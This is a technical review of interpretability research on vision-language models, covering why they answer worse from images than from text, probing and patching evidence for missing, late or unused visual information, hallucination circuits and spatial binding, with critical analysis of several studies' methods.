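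For the best models, part of the remaining gap may come from unclear pictures. Two people asked to choose each picture's intended concept from four options were right about 92.0% and 89.2% of the pictures. If the unclear pictures were spread evenly, more than a third of the questions would contain at least one, but the errors were concentrated in specialised subjects such as virology. The size of the gap also depends on how the researchers select questions. When they replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash with GPT-5 mini in two of the filtering steps, the gap for Gemini 3 Flash grew from 4.2 to 7.7 points, though the ranking of the nine retested models stayed the same.

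Models trained to reason in writing had an average gap of 10.1 points, compared with 25.5 for the others. Asking ordinary models to think step by step did not reliably reduce the gap, so the reasoning models' advantage probably comes from their training. Training on questions with pictures also helped. The gap in a version of Qwen2-VL 7B was 23.2 points after standard training, 26.8 when the researchers added more text-only examples, and 16.7 when they replaced words in those same examples with pictures.

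Images can also change how a model works out an answer. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, turned whole questions into images of text. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-5.2 scored 95.8% from text and 96.5% from images, while Qwen3-VL 8B fell from 93.6% to 30.7%. Qwen3-VL could still read the images, since it scored 94.8% when it first transcribed each problem and then answered from its transcript.

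Qwen3-VL stopped working through the problems when they were shown as images. Its answers averaged 617 characters for text and only 32 for images. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned it to answer the image version of each problem with the worked solution it had written for the text version, and its score on images rose to 92.7%. They changed only the language model, not the image encoder.

Shortened reasoning can't explain the gap in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, because its prompts asked for a single word or number in both versions. So gaps on matched questions can have different causes. In *VISTA-Bench* (2026), which also presents question text as an image, the small open model Ovis2.5 9B lost 1.0 point on perception questions, 9.4 on reasoning and 15.7 on knowledge. These uneven losses suggest that reading the characters was not its main difficulty.

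Small changes in presentation can also create or remove a gap between text and image accuracy. Qwen2.5-VL 32B scored 95.1% on GSM8K from text and 94.9% when both the instruction and the problem were in the image. It scored 4.5% when Sun and colleagues typed the instruction and left only the problem in the image. Changing only the font shifted some models' accuracy by up to 38 points, and handwriting was the hardest. On questions about scientific articles, all five models they tested did better with images of the real pages than with text. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 51.9% to 77.3%. The researchers suggest this is because such pages resemble the documents in the models' training data.

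A larger gap remains in more recent models when they have to work out the layout of a scene. *CueClash* (Dan, 2026) tested models on rendered scenes of simple objects, asking them to judge statements such as "the cube would fit between the other two objects." Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Model | From the picture | From coordinates | From coordinates, with exact definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
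| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86% | 96% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 92% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82% | 93% | 99.5% |

The first two columns give the fair comparison, because the definitions clarify words such as "between" that remain ambiguous in the picture version. They differ by 10 to 14 points at low reasoning effort. The two versions still contain different information. The coordinates state positions that a model has to estimate from the picture, and they show whether two objects touch even when a third object hides the point of contact. Claude Opus 5.5 judged only 10% of these hidden contacts correctly from the picture.

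## Whether the visual evidence is missing, late or unused

A VLM may call a red traffic light green for several reasons. Its visual tokens may never have contained the colour. The colour may have become usable only after the components that needed it had run. Or the colour may have been available in time but influenced the answer less than something else, such as what the model learned about typical scenes.

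Missing evidence suggests improving the image encoder, late evidence suggests aligning the image with text earlier, and unused evidence suggests changing how the decoder uses the image. Experiments should also give different results in the three cases.

| Diagnosis | What a probe should find | What should correct the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The right answer isn't readable from the visual tokens at any layer | Only visual tokens from a clearer image |
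| Late | It becomes readable in the later layers | Copying late visual tokens into an earlier layer |
| Unused | It is readable early, and as easily when the model is wrong as when it is right | Strengthening the visual signal or weakening a competing one |

### Estimating how much evidence goes unused

Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, estimated how many errors occur even though the evidence is present. They asked two open VLMs, LLaVA-1.6 7B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B, multiple-choice questions about the colour, material or shape of one object in a photograph. People had labelled the objects' locations and attributes in all 6,074 photographs.

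Their probe, VELens, looks for the colour of a traffic light as follows.

1. It applies the logit lens at every layer to the visual tokens that cover the traffic light.
2. It compares the rank of "red" with the ranks of the other colours. There are ten others with four spellings each, which makes 40 competing tokens. If "red" outranks 36 of them, the score is 36/40 = 0.9.
3. It combines the scores of the visual tokens into one score per layer.
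4. A classifier turns the layer scores into a yes or no. It learned to do this from attributes that people had marked as present or absent.

A second probe checks whether the model has located the object. Its most accurate version measures attention from the object's name in the question to the object's location in the image. Together, the two probes ranked a present attribute above an absent one about 95% of the time for LLaVA and 91% for Qwen. Veikherman and colleagues count the evidence as unused when both probes succeed on a question the model got wrong, which happened in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's.

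Because the probes make mistakes, the researchers also derived bounds. For the lower bound, they added noise to the object, which makes the evidence harder to detect, and ran the probes again on the same errors:

lower bound = 1 − (share of errors with no evidence detected) / (share with none detected after adding noise)

For LLaVA, the first share is 15.6%, and the reported lower bound of 77.5% implies that the second is about 69%. The formula assumes that when evidence is missing, the probes indicate this at least as often as they do for the noisy images. If so, the 15.6% must include at least 69% of the errors with missing evidence, so those make up at most 22.5% of all errors. The lower bound for Qwen is 61.0%. A similar upper bound, based on images with blurred surroundings, is not very informative because blurring helped the probes so little.

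The assumption could fail if, for example, a model encodes that an object is a fire engine but not what colour it is. The probe may still give a positive result for red, because most fire engines are red. Noise hides the fire engine along with its colour, so this error would be less common on the noisy images than on the originals. If the probes recognised only 40% of the real cases of missing evidence, LLaVA's lower bound would fall to 1 − 0.156/0.40 = 61%. That is still most of its errors, so the general conclusion is fairly robust for these questions.

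The estimate doesn't separate unused evidence from late evidence, because VELens considers all layers together. In Qwen2.5-VL, evidence for materials is strong from the early layers, but evidence for colours and objects rises sharply near the final layer. Late evidence may therefore account for some of the 70.0%, although the logit lens can make information appear to arrive later than it does.

In a final test, Veikherman and colleagues increased the attention from the text to the object's region at every layer. This corrected 25.2% of the errors with detected evidence and 12% of those without, a difference that supports their diagnosis. But about three quarters of the errors with detected evidence remained despite the added attention.

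### Evidence that is readable but no longer matters

A probe can read information from the image positions at a depth where those positions no longer affect the answer. Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*, measured where this effect ends in seven open VLMs with 7 to 24 billion weights. They blurred, darkened or added noise to photographs and selected questions that a model answered correctly from the clean photograph but wrongly from the damaged one. They then ran the model on the damaged photograph and, at one layer, replaced the activations at all the image positions with those from the clean photograph. If the right answer returned, the model still depended on the image positions at that layer.

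Replacing the visual tokens at the first layer tested repaired 92–100% of the answers. At the last layer, it repaired 0–2%, while replacing the tokens after the image repaired 99–100%. By then, attention had carried the relevant information from the image to the question. The repair limit in the table is the layer at which replacing the visual tokens becomes less than half as effective as it was at the start. These figures come from MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images.

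| Model | Layers | Repair limit | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 32 | 10.0 | 31% |
| Idefics3 8B | 32 | 10.6 | 33% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 40 | 15.6 | 39% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 32 | 13.0 | 40% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 36 | 17.4 | 48% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 28 | 14.1 | 50% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 48 | 26.4 | 55% |

The handover from image to text positions is gradual. For 1.3 to 4.4 layers before the limit, clean tokens at either set of positions are enough to recover the answer in at least half the cases. In the five models that Bhutani and colleagues probed, linear probes and the logit lens could still detect visual evidence after the limit. So a colour that a probe finds in the visual tokens at layer 25 of LLaVA-1.5 is present in the model, but the rest of the network is unlikely to use it from those tokens.

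In *Encoded but Disconnected*, Zhang (2026) argues that the same gap exists in the middle layers. Zhang gave three VLMs yes-or-no questions about whether an object appears in an image and applied the logit lens at the last token. In 68–91% of the errors, at least one middle layer ranked the right answer first. Zhang then copied activations from other runs into the failed ones, which corrected at most one out of 50 answers at any layer and position.

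Both results are weaker than they look. In errors where the right answer was "yes", a middle layer ranked it first 95–100% of the time, compared with under 5% where the right answer was "no". Middle layers that favoured "yes" regardless of the image would produce the same pattern, so the readings may contain little visual evidence.

The patching test has a different problem, because Zhang copied activations only from questions with the opposite right answer. If the right answer is "yes" and the model wrongly says "no", the copied activations come from a question whose right answer is "no", so they support the mistake. The model would probably still answer "no" even if it relied on them completely.

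### When the image contradicts what the model expects

Images of objects in unusual colours test more directly whether a model leaves visual evidence unused, because the competing answer is known in advance. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, showed ten VLMs 493 such images. A model that answers "yellow" for a blue banana has followed its prior knowledge instead of the image.

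The researchers used the logit lens at the last token to find the layer where "blue" overtakes "yellow", which was between 36% and 71% of the way through the models. By the final layer, "blue" was ahead in 58% of cases for InternVL2 8B and 96% for LLaVA-OneVision 7B. Larger versions did better, with "blue" ahead in 87% of cases for InternVL2 26B, and in 96% for Qwen2-VL 72B compared with 75% for Qwen2-VL 7B.

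Nooralahzadeh and colleagues compared a model's activations for a blue banana with those for a normal one to test whether models had missed the colour when they wrongly answered "yellow". The distance between the two sets of activations was about the same for right and wrong answers, with ratios from 0.81 to 1.20 across the ten models. It should have been smaller for wrong answers if the models had failed to encode the unusual colour. Linear probes could tell the colours apart a tenth of the way through every model, and their confidence differed by less than 0.03 between right and wrong answers.

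This is a good reason to doubt that missing visual evidence is the main cause of these errors. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the distance measures any difference between the activations, and that more specific probes would better test whether the model encodes the colour itself. They also report a correlation of 0.85 between a model's average lead for the visual answer at the final layer and its success rate, but this adds little because they count an answer as a success when the visual answer leads at that layer.

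Timing doesn't explain the failures well either. LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL2 8B have similar crossover depths, at 60% and 66%, but very different success rates.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues then patched activations from runs with the normal banana into runs with the blue one and counted how often the answer changed from "blue" to "yellow". They did this in nine of the models, at a layer chosen from the crossover analysis.

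| Positions patched | Answers changed from "blue" to "yellow" |
|---|---|
| Last token only | 0–1% |
| Text tokens only | 0–2% |
| Visual tokens only | 51–84% |
| All tokens | 60–84% |

Researchers often patch only the last token in text models, but here that almost never worked. The colour is spread over many visual tokens, and attention heads in later layers can read it again from there. If a patch changes the last token's vector but the visual tokens still encode blue, those heads can restore "blue" before the model answers, so a failed patch at a middle layer doesn't show that the layer is unimportant. Patching the last token must work at a late enough layer, since the model computes its answer from that position after the final layer.

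The patches show that visual tokens cause the correct answers, but not why they fail to produce correct answers in the other cases. Replacing a blue banana with a yellow one removes the evidence for "blue" and adds evidence for "yellow", so the answer should change however the model weighs the image against prior knowledge. To show that prior knowledge overrides the image, one would need to find the components that promote "yellow" when the banana is blue, then weaken them.

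The researchers tried strengthening the visual signal in three models by adding the average difference between activations for unusual and normal images to all tokens, or by adjusting learned features in a similar way. At the best layer for each model, the better of the two methods raised accuracy by 2.0 to 3.8 percentage points on 293 images, removing 14% to 29% of the errors. Early layers worked best. In InternVL2 8B, the gain was 3.8 points at layer 3 but at most 0.3 near the crossover. This is consistent with the visual evidence being unused in some of the errors, but it doesn't explain the rest.

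### Failing to recognise and failing to recall

Some wrong answers about images have little to do with vision. For example, a model may recognise an actor in a photograph but lack the information to say when the actor was born. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) separates such errors from failures of recognition in four open VLMs with 7 to 12 billion weights. It uses questions about celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings from the PopVQA dataset, and about plants and animals from iNaturalist.

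For each question, they first asked the model whether the image showed the correct person or thing, then asked the same about three wrong names. The model passed if it got all four right. If it passed but answered the original question wrongly, they asked that question again with the correct name included. The table gives the range across the four models, as a share of all questions.

| Outcome | PopVQA | iNaturalist |
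|---|---|---|
| Fails the recognition check | 9–23% | 6–26% |
| Recognises the subject, but answers correctly only when given the name | 14–21% | 13–21% |
| Recognises the subject, but is wrong even when given the name | 37–38% | 51–64% |

In most cases, the largest group consists of facts the model can't supply even when it has the name. A better image encoder or earlier visual processing would not help with those. The late and unused diagnoses could explain only the middle row. That row may also include some recognition failures, because confirming a name is easier than producing it. For example, a model might confirm that an insect is a pale tussock moth without being able to identify one unaided.

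The model's activations are of little use for predicting which kind of factual failure will occur. Vo and colleagues trained classifiers on activations from before the model began its answer. Activations at the visual tokens best predicted whether the model recognised the subject, and those at the last tokens of the prompt best predicted whether it would answer correctly. But when the classifiers had to separate facts the model didn't know from facts it could give when it had the subject's name, the best one scored 53.5, against 49.8 for chance.

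*Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) proposes that timing explains the cases in the middle row. When a text model processes a name, MLPs in its early layers retrieve facts about the named subject. In a VLM, the visual tokens may represent the subject clearly only in the middle layers, after those early MLPs have already run.

They compared each VLM with the language model it was built on, or with the same VLM given text where no separate version existed. They discarded every image whose subject the VLM couldn't name, but 11 of 14 VLMs still answered fewer questions correctly from images than from text. LLaVA-1.5 13B fell from 44% with text to 28% with images, while Gemma 3 12B scored 40% with both. Nikankin and colleagues had found a 14-point gap for Gemma on factual recall without removing misidentified images. The two studies used different questions, but their results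 suggest that recognition failures account for much of Gemma's gap.

Probing supports the timing explanation for the LLaVA models. Linear probes identified the subject of an image poorly from these models' early layers and much better from the middle layers onwards. In Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B, which lost little or no accuracy, probes worked well from the early layers. Attribution patching also showed that these two models use the early MLPs for both images and text, while the LLaVA models use them only for text.

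Venhoff and colleagues tested the cause in three LLaVA models. For each model, they took 100 questions that the VLM got wrong and its language model got right. They then copied the outputs of the early MLPs from the language model, which had been given the name, into the VLM. This corrected 35% of the answers on average, compared with 16% when they copied the same outputs to random positions and 13% for back-patching.

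Part of the gain over random positions comes from how the positions were chosen. The researchers picked each one by estimating where the copied outputs would most favour the language model's answer, and on these questions that answer was always right. The result shows that the LLaVA models can use these outputs, but it probably overstates how many errors come from timing.

Asking the models to reason step by step gives mixed support for the idea that late recognition causes errors. If a model writes the subject's name, the name enters the network at the first layer, so models with late recognition should benefit most. LLaVA-1.5 13B improved by 9 points, but LLaVA-1.5 7B lost one. The largest gains, of 15 points, went to Pixtral Large and to Qwen2.5-VL 7B, where recognition is early, so writing out the reasoning must also help in some other way.

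### Moving early visual tokens into late layers

The gains from back-patching seem to conflict with a result from Shanbhag and colleagues. They copied early visual tokens into the last three of PaliGemma 3B's 18 layers and saw little change in the output. They measured the change with KL divergence, which is zero when the output probabilities stay the same. The divergence averaged 0.20 for visual tokens and 34.23 for text tokens. They concluded that only the text tokens change much as they pass through the model.

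The large effect for text is almost inevitable, though, because the text tokens include the last one, from which the model computes its answer. Resetting that token to an early state at the end of the network leaves no later layers to rebuild the answer. The effect for visual tokens is probably small because the last few layers take little information from them. In the work on repair limits, replacing visual tokens at the last layer tested repaired almost no answers in any of the seven models, although the clean and damaged images were clearly different.

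Another measurement from the same study suggests that the visual tokens change across layers. When Shanbhag and colleagues copied the early visual tokens into the middle layers, the KL divergence rose to 0.89. If the tokens had stayed the same, the layer they were copied into would have made little difference.

Their other evidence for stability is that each visual token's cosine similarity from one layer to the next stays at about 0.91 or higher through most of the model. But small changes can add up. If the similarity between neighbouring layers were 0.95 and each change went in a new direction, the similarity after ten layers would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60.

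The two patching results are therefore compatible. Moving early tokens into late layers has little effect because the model has mostly finished taking information from those positions by then. Back-patching changes the positions before the model uses them, so even a modest improvement in the tokens can affect the answer.

In Qwen2-VL 7B, back-patching for arithmetic worked best with layers 11 and 7, both of which come before that model's repair limit of 14.1. The model was therefore still using the visual tokens at layer 11. Extra processing would explain the benefit at least as well as recovering information that had arrived too late.

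The evidence from Shanbhag and colleagues is also narrow. They used 100 to 200 images and mostly asked one question, how many objects were in the picture. They repeated some of their PaliGemma 3B measurements on Qwen2-VL 2B and PaliGemma 2 10B, and they acknowledge that larger models may behave differently.

### How the useful layers vary with the task

*From Patching to Pruning Visual Computation in Vision Language Models* also tested where visual processing matters by replacing computations at the visual tokens with fixed averages. In Qwen2.5-VL 3B, the middle layers sensitive to this replacement were roughly 14 to 21.

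The amount of processing a model could skip varied widely between tasks. The researchers chose layers for each task so that accuracy on 100 validation questions fell by no more than 3%, then tested the choice on new questions. The table shows the results for LLaVA-NeXT 7B.

| Task | Computation saved | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where objects are in relation to each other (What's Up, COCO images) | 89% | 57.6% | 51.1% |
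| Whether an object is present (POPE) | 51% | 84.8% | 83.1% |
| Reading text in images (TextVQA) | 44% | 60.1% | 52.4% |
| General questions about scenes (GQA) | 34% | 63.9% | 59.8% |

On three of the four tasks, accuracy on new questions fell by more than the 3% limit. With only 100 validation questions, a few lucky answers can make a layer look unnecessary, so these figures are a rough guide to which layers a task needs.

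The repair limits varied less, differing by at most 1.5 layers between MMBench and GQA in six of the seven models. In the seventh, Gemma 4 12B, the limit was 26.4 on MMBench and 22.4 on GQA.

*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (Salazar, Frank and colleagues, 2026) explains some of the variation. Visual information can reach the last token straight from the visual tokens (the direct route) or by way of the question's tokens (the text route).

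Salazar and colleagues paired images that called for different answers to the same question. They ran Qwen3-VL 4B on one image and replaced the question's tokens at every layer with those from the run on the other image. If the answer changed to fit the other image, the model was using the text route. Separately, they blocked attention along each route and measured the change in accuracy.

| Task | Answers that followed the text route | Accuracy change when the last token can't read the image | Accuracy change when the question can't read the image |
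|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an object in a photograph | 3% | +1.4 points | −2.7 points |
| Relative position of two objects in photographs | 91% | −1.5 points | −34.9 points |
| Position of one object in a photograph | 90% | +3.6 points | −18.3 points |
| Position of one coloured shape | 0% | 0.0 points | 0.0 points |

The model named objects by the direct route and compared their positions by the text route. To identify a single object's position, it used the direct route with simple shapes and the text route with photographs, perhaps because in a photograph it first had to find the object among others. When Salazar and colleagues listed the possible answers in the prompt, more of the information for naming objects went through the text route.

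The question format affects how far the repair limits apply. When Qwen3-VL 4B named objects without a list of answers, replacing its visual tokens even in late layers changed the answer. Bhutani and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, which favour the text route and so probably make the visual tokens stop affecting the answer at an earlier layer. With an open question, evidence that appears at the image positions only in late layers might still affect the answer.

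In the first row of the table, blocking the direct route didn't lower the model's accuracy, even though the model normally names objects by that route. It could use the question's tokens instead, which already held enough information about the image. Salazar and colleagues confirmed this by giving the model random noise as its image, along with the question's tokens from a run on the real photograph. The model still named 82% of the objects correctly. Blocking only the direct route might therefore have led someone to conclude that the last token doesn't use the image, when it normally gets the answer directly from the image.

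## Circuits behind hallucinated objects and spatial mistakes

Researchers have proposed specific circuits for object hallucination, in which a VLM reports something that isn't in the picture, and for confusion about where objects are in relation to each other.

### Grounding and hallucination components

*Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) studies five open VLMs with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a photograph. POPE's adversarial version asks about absent objects that often appear alongside the ones shown, such as a fork when the photograph shows only a knife and a plate. A model hallucinates if it answers "yes" to such a question.

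They used activation patching to look for the components involved. They first added noise to the visual tokens to reduce the model's accuracy to chance, then restored the normal output of one attention block or MLP at a time and measured how far this moved the logits towards the right answer. Finally, they compared each component's average effect on questions the model got right with its average effect on hallucinations.

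Components whose effect is clearly larger on correct answers form the "visual grounding pathway", and those whose effect is clearly larger on hallucinations form the "hallucination pathway". The models have 11 to 29 grounding components and 6 to 30 hallucination components.

The table gives the average effect of restoring one component. A positive number means that it favours the right answer.

| Model | Grounding, model right | Grounding, model hallucinates | Hallucination pathway, model right | Hallucination pathway, model hallucinates |
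|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | +1.59 | −1.08 | −0.53 | +0.01 |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | +0.51 | −0.31 | −0.01 | +0.22 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | +0.13 | −0.07 | −0.05 | +0.06 |
| InternVL3 8B | +0.83 | −0.31 | −0.09 | −0.16 |
| InternVL3 14B | +0.67 | −0.28 | −0.46 | +0.09 |

In every model, the grounding components switch from supporting the correct answer to supporting the hallucinated one. Liu and colleagues think the components that should carry the visual evidence have come to reflect the model's priors instead. They conclude that the evidence itself isn't missing or weak in these cases.

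The switch is weaker evidence than it seems, because the method would produce it in any component that passes on the model's decision. Suppose the two answers have equal logits under noise. Without noise, the model favours the right answer by 4 logits on one question and the wrong answer by 2 on another. A component that passes on a quarter of this preference will have an effect of +1 on the first question and −0.5 on the second, even if it contains no visual evidence. Selecting components that have a larger effect on questions the model gets right will tend to pick it.

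The name "hallucination pathway" is also a poor fit. In four of the five models, restoring the pathway's components during hallucinations moved the answer slightly towards the correct one on average. The components were included in the pathway because they worked against the correct answer on questions the model got right.

### Scaling down the hallucination pathway

Liu and colleagues then multiplied the outputs of the hallucination components by a factor below one, usually 0.5, whenever the model ran. In LLaVA-1.6, scaling down all 30 components lowered accuracy by 9 points, so they scaled down only the ten strongest.

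The last column of the table isn't in the paper. It can be calculated from the other two columns if half the questions are about objects that are present, as in the 100 questions used to choose the factor.

| Model | Hallucination rate | Accuracy | Present objects the model denies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 8.4% → 4.0% | 88.2% → 87.2% | 15.2% → 21.6% |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 5.0% → 3.0% | 88.5% → 88.5% | 18.0% → 20.0% |
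| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 18.4% → 4.4% | 84.8% → 84.6% | 12.0% → 26.4% |
| InternVL3 8B | 15.6% → 5.6% | 88.4% → 86.4% | 7.6% → 21.6% |
| InternVL3 14B | 15.5% → 9.0% | 88.0% → 87.8% | 8.5% → 15.4% |

The largest reduction in hallucinations was 76%, or 14 points, in Llama 3.2 Vision, while its accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. To leave accuracy almost unchanged, the model must have missed objects that were present more often, by about the same amount. None of the models made fewer errors overall.

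The experiment therefore confirms that these components push the model towards "yes", but not that they are specific to hallucination. One could test this without modifying the model, by accepting "yes" only when its logit exceeds that of "no" by a set margin, chosen to give the same hallucination rate as the intervention. If this rule missed as many real objects, a general tendency to say "yes" would explain the result just as well.

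Liu and colleagues argue against a general tendency because removing the grounding components instead reduces accuracy to chance in all five models. But removing 11 to 29 attention blocks and MLPs would damage most models, and four of the five stopped answering "yes" to absent objects altogether. Weakening the grounding components, the supposed source of visual evidence, can also reduce hallucinations. Halving their outputs in InternVL3 14B cut its hallucination rate from 20% to 8% on the 100 selection questions and raised accuracy from 87% to 89%.

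The choice of components matters. When Liu and colleagues scaled down random components in three models, hallucinations increased slightly on average over five random sets. Using several sets is important, as Kadir and Sonntag (2026) show in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* They selected attention heads in Qwen3-VL 8B in 12 ways, based on how much each head attends to the relevant part of an image. They then forced the heads to attend to either the right or the wrong region and measured how much the right answer's probability differed between the two. For random heads from the same layers, the difference ranged from −0.34 to +0.84 depending on the set, and none of the 12 selections did reliably better. Yet blocking some of the selected sets from the image did far more harm than blocking random heads, so the heads that can change an answer are not necessarily the ones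 the model depends on.

Liu and colleagues also tested their intervention on AMBER, which has separate questions about objects, their attributes and the relations between them. The intervention reduced relational errors by 36% to 47% in three models but by only 6% in LLaVA-1.6, and slightly increased them in InternVL3 14B. It reduced attribute errors by 23% in Llama and 17% in InternVL3 8B, with little or no improvement in the others. Liu and colleagues suggest that relational errors, like invented objects, come from learned associations between things that usually go together, while attribute errors come from imprecise vision.

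The right answer to every AMBER question in this test is "no", so a model that says "no" more often will make fewer errors. Qwen3-VL's error rate fell by 16.5 points on relation questions and by less than one point on attribute questions, which is some evidence for a more specific mechanism. However, a general push towards "no" could also produce this difference if the model was closer to changing its answer on relation questions.

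A similar trade-off appears in image captions. In *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026) chose 32 heads in LLaVA-1.5 7B that attend less to the image around hallucinated words. They trained small changes to those heads and penalised object words when the heads attended little to the image. The share of captions with a hallucinated object fell from 37% to 23%, but the captions also shrank from 61 words to 30, and the share of real objects they mentioned fell from 78% to 70%.

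Shorter captions explain part of this improvement. When Sandhu and colleagues limited captions from both models to 64 tokens, the original model hallucinated in 28.0% of captions and the modified one in 21.5%, although the modified model's captions were still shorter. Training random heads in the same layers didn't help, so the selected heads particularly influence what the model mentions.

### Two sources of information about position

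To answer a question about where something is, a model has to link each object to its position. Researchers call this binding. Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, studied how five open VLMs do it. Their simplest images show three coloured squares in a row. If the squares are red, green and blue from left to right, the model has to complete "The color of the square to the left of the green square is" with "red".

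They first replaced the vector at the last token with one from another image, where the answer was "black", the colour of the right-hand square. When they patched before layer 20, Qwen2-VL 7B still answered "red". In layers 20 to 22, it answered "blue", the colour of the right-hand square in its own image, and after layer 22 it answered "black". So the model first determines which position the question refers to, then retrieves the colour found there.

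Cui and colleagues trained linear probes on the squares' visual tokens, as output by the image encoder, to find where the position information comes from. The probes distinguished left, middle and right almost perfectly. They also classified the empty background above and below the left square as "left", and the background around the other two squares followed the same pattern. Each square therefore lies in a vertical strip of tokens that all carry its position.

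The main experiment copies these strips from one image into another. The original image has a red square on the left and a blue square on the right, and the second image has the squares swapped. The researchers replace the original's left strip with the second image's right strip, and the original's right strip with the second image's left strip. Red and blue stay in the same places in the token sequence, but each now carries the other's position signal.

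| Strip in the original image | Colour before and after | Position signal before | Position signal after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Red | Left | Right |
| Right | Blue | Right | Left |

After the exchange, Qwen2-VL answers "blue" when asked what is to the left of the green square. The exchange works on the encoder's output and at every decoder layer up to about 24. Exchanging only the tokens that cover the squares doesn't reliably change the answer. These results are strong evidence that the model uses position information from the image encoder and that much of this information is in the background.

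The other mechanism is in the language decoder. Cui and colleagues removed the encoder's position signal by replacing each square's tokens with those of a single square in the middle of an image, and the background tokens with those of an empty image. Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell from 100% to 60%, where chance is 33%. Swapping just the squares' tokens now changed the answer, but only in layers 11 to 20. Without the encoder's signal, the decoder seems to compute the order itself and store it at the objects' tokens.

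Cui and colleagues consider this a secondary mechanism that supports the encoder's signal. The experiment shows that the decoder can work out an order, but it is weaker evidence of how much the decoder normally does so, because the spliced inputs are unlike any real image. The balance between the two mechanisms also varies by model. In Pixtral 12B, exchanging strips worked only in layers 8 to 17, the same layers in which the decoder builds its own order. Pixtral was also the least accurate of the five models, at 55% on the squares.

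### Correcting spatial mistakes in photographs

Cui and colleagues next tried to correct mistakes about real photographs by adding the probes' directions to every visual token. They asked the models whether one object was left or right of another, or above or below it. When they chose the best strength for each question, this corrected 54.5% of Qwen2-VL 2B's mistakes and 40.2% of Gemma 3 4B's. Random directions corrected 13.1% and 9.6%.

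These figures are upper limits, because choosing the best strength for each question requires knowing the right answer. They also leave out the answers that the change makes worse. With one fixed strength for all 440 questions, Qwen2-VL 2B improved from 60.0% to 70.9%. Gemma improved only from 52.7% to 53.6%, because the change corrected 22.6% of its mistakes but turned 18.5% of its right answers into wrong ones.

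The gains for Qwen2-VL 2B show that these directions influence spatial answers, but they don't show that the model's mistakes came from a weak position signal. The paper's formula adds the same vector to every visual token, which leaves the difference between tokens on the left and right unchanged, so the change must help in some less direct way. Larger models also make few such mistakes. Qwen3-VL 8B already answered 98.6% of these questions correctly.

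### How training on images changes binding in text

Training on images can also affect how a model links items in text. Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing to Generalize*, gave models long lists of statements such as "Orange is liked by John" and "John lives in Mumbai", then asked where the person who likes oranges lives. Qwen3-VL 8B got 76.0% right, compared with 62.6% for Qwen3 8B, the text-only model it was built on.

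To find out why, they trained a small 12-layer transformer on a similar task. The model reads "red circle, green triangle", then reads that the circle goes with item A and the triangle with item B, and has to say which item goes with red. Training lists had at most eight objects, and the test used text lists with up to 32.

| Training | Accuracy on lists longer than eight |
|---|---|
| Text only | 37.2% |
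| Text with meaningless filler tokens | 57.5% |
| Text, then images, then a mixture | 69.5% |
| The same with filler tokens | 83.6% |

Buzeta and colleagues used patching to find out how the models made the link. The text-only model mainly matched positions. It represented "red" and "circle" as both belonging to the first pair, without combining them into a red circle. After training on images, the model copied the colour to the token for the shape, or the shape to the token for the colour, and matched the content. The researchers think the change happens because an object can appear anywhere in an image, so its position is useless for this task. Matching content also works on lists longer than those seen in training, where matching positions fails.

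The filler tokens were a test of whether the model had merely become used to longer inputs, since an image adds many tokens. Filler produced a gain of 20 points, compared with 32 from images, so input length could account for much of the improvement. But the model still relied mainly on position with filler, so input length doesn't explain the change in method.

The evidence from full-sized models is less clear. In three generations of Qwen, the VLM relied more on content relative to position than its text-only counterpart did. The ratio of content to position rose from 1.82 to 2.46 in Qwen3 and from 1.38 to 1.50 in Qwen2. Yet Buzeta and colleagues found almost the same accuracy for the Qwen2 text model (30.6%) and VLM (30.8%). The released VLMs may also differ from the text models in other parts of their training.

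These results don't conflict with the work on coloured squares, because a model needs an object's position to say what is to the left of it, but not to say which item goes with red.

### Attribution graphs for images

Anthropic used attribution graphs to trace addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) extended the method to a VLM in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*. They trained a transcoder for each of the 34 decoder layers of Gemma 3 4B and traced a handful of prompts.

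For a picture of Mars, the graph leads from visual features for planets to a feature that combines the planet's appearance with its name. Planet features also activate features for rockets and space shuttles, although the picture contains neither. For a picture of a sea otter, the graph includes features for sea lions, for animals with "sea" in their names, and for the part of the Pacific coast where sea otters live. Features that combine appearance and meaning emerge only around layer 20, although some number features seem to combine the two earlier.

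Yang and colleagues tested the Mars graph by suppressing its visual features for Mars and activating those they had found for Earth. The later features and the model's answer both changed to Earth. This supports the labels, but it is weaker evidence about the original model because they ran the test on a version of Gemma with transcoders in place of its MLPs. They also judged the results by inspection.

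When Gemma is shown a picture of a hand with six fingers, it answers that there are five. The graph connects the image to features that combine a hand with the number five, and connects those features to the answer. The logit for "6" is no higher than the logits for unrelated digits such as 1 or 7. Gemma seems to rely on a learned association between hands and the number five instead of counting, even though it has features that respond to groups of three objects.

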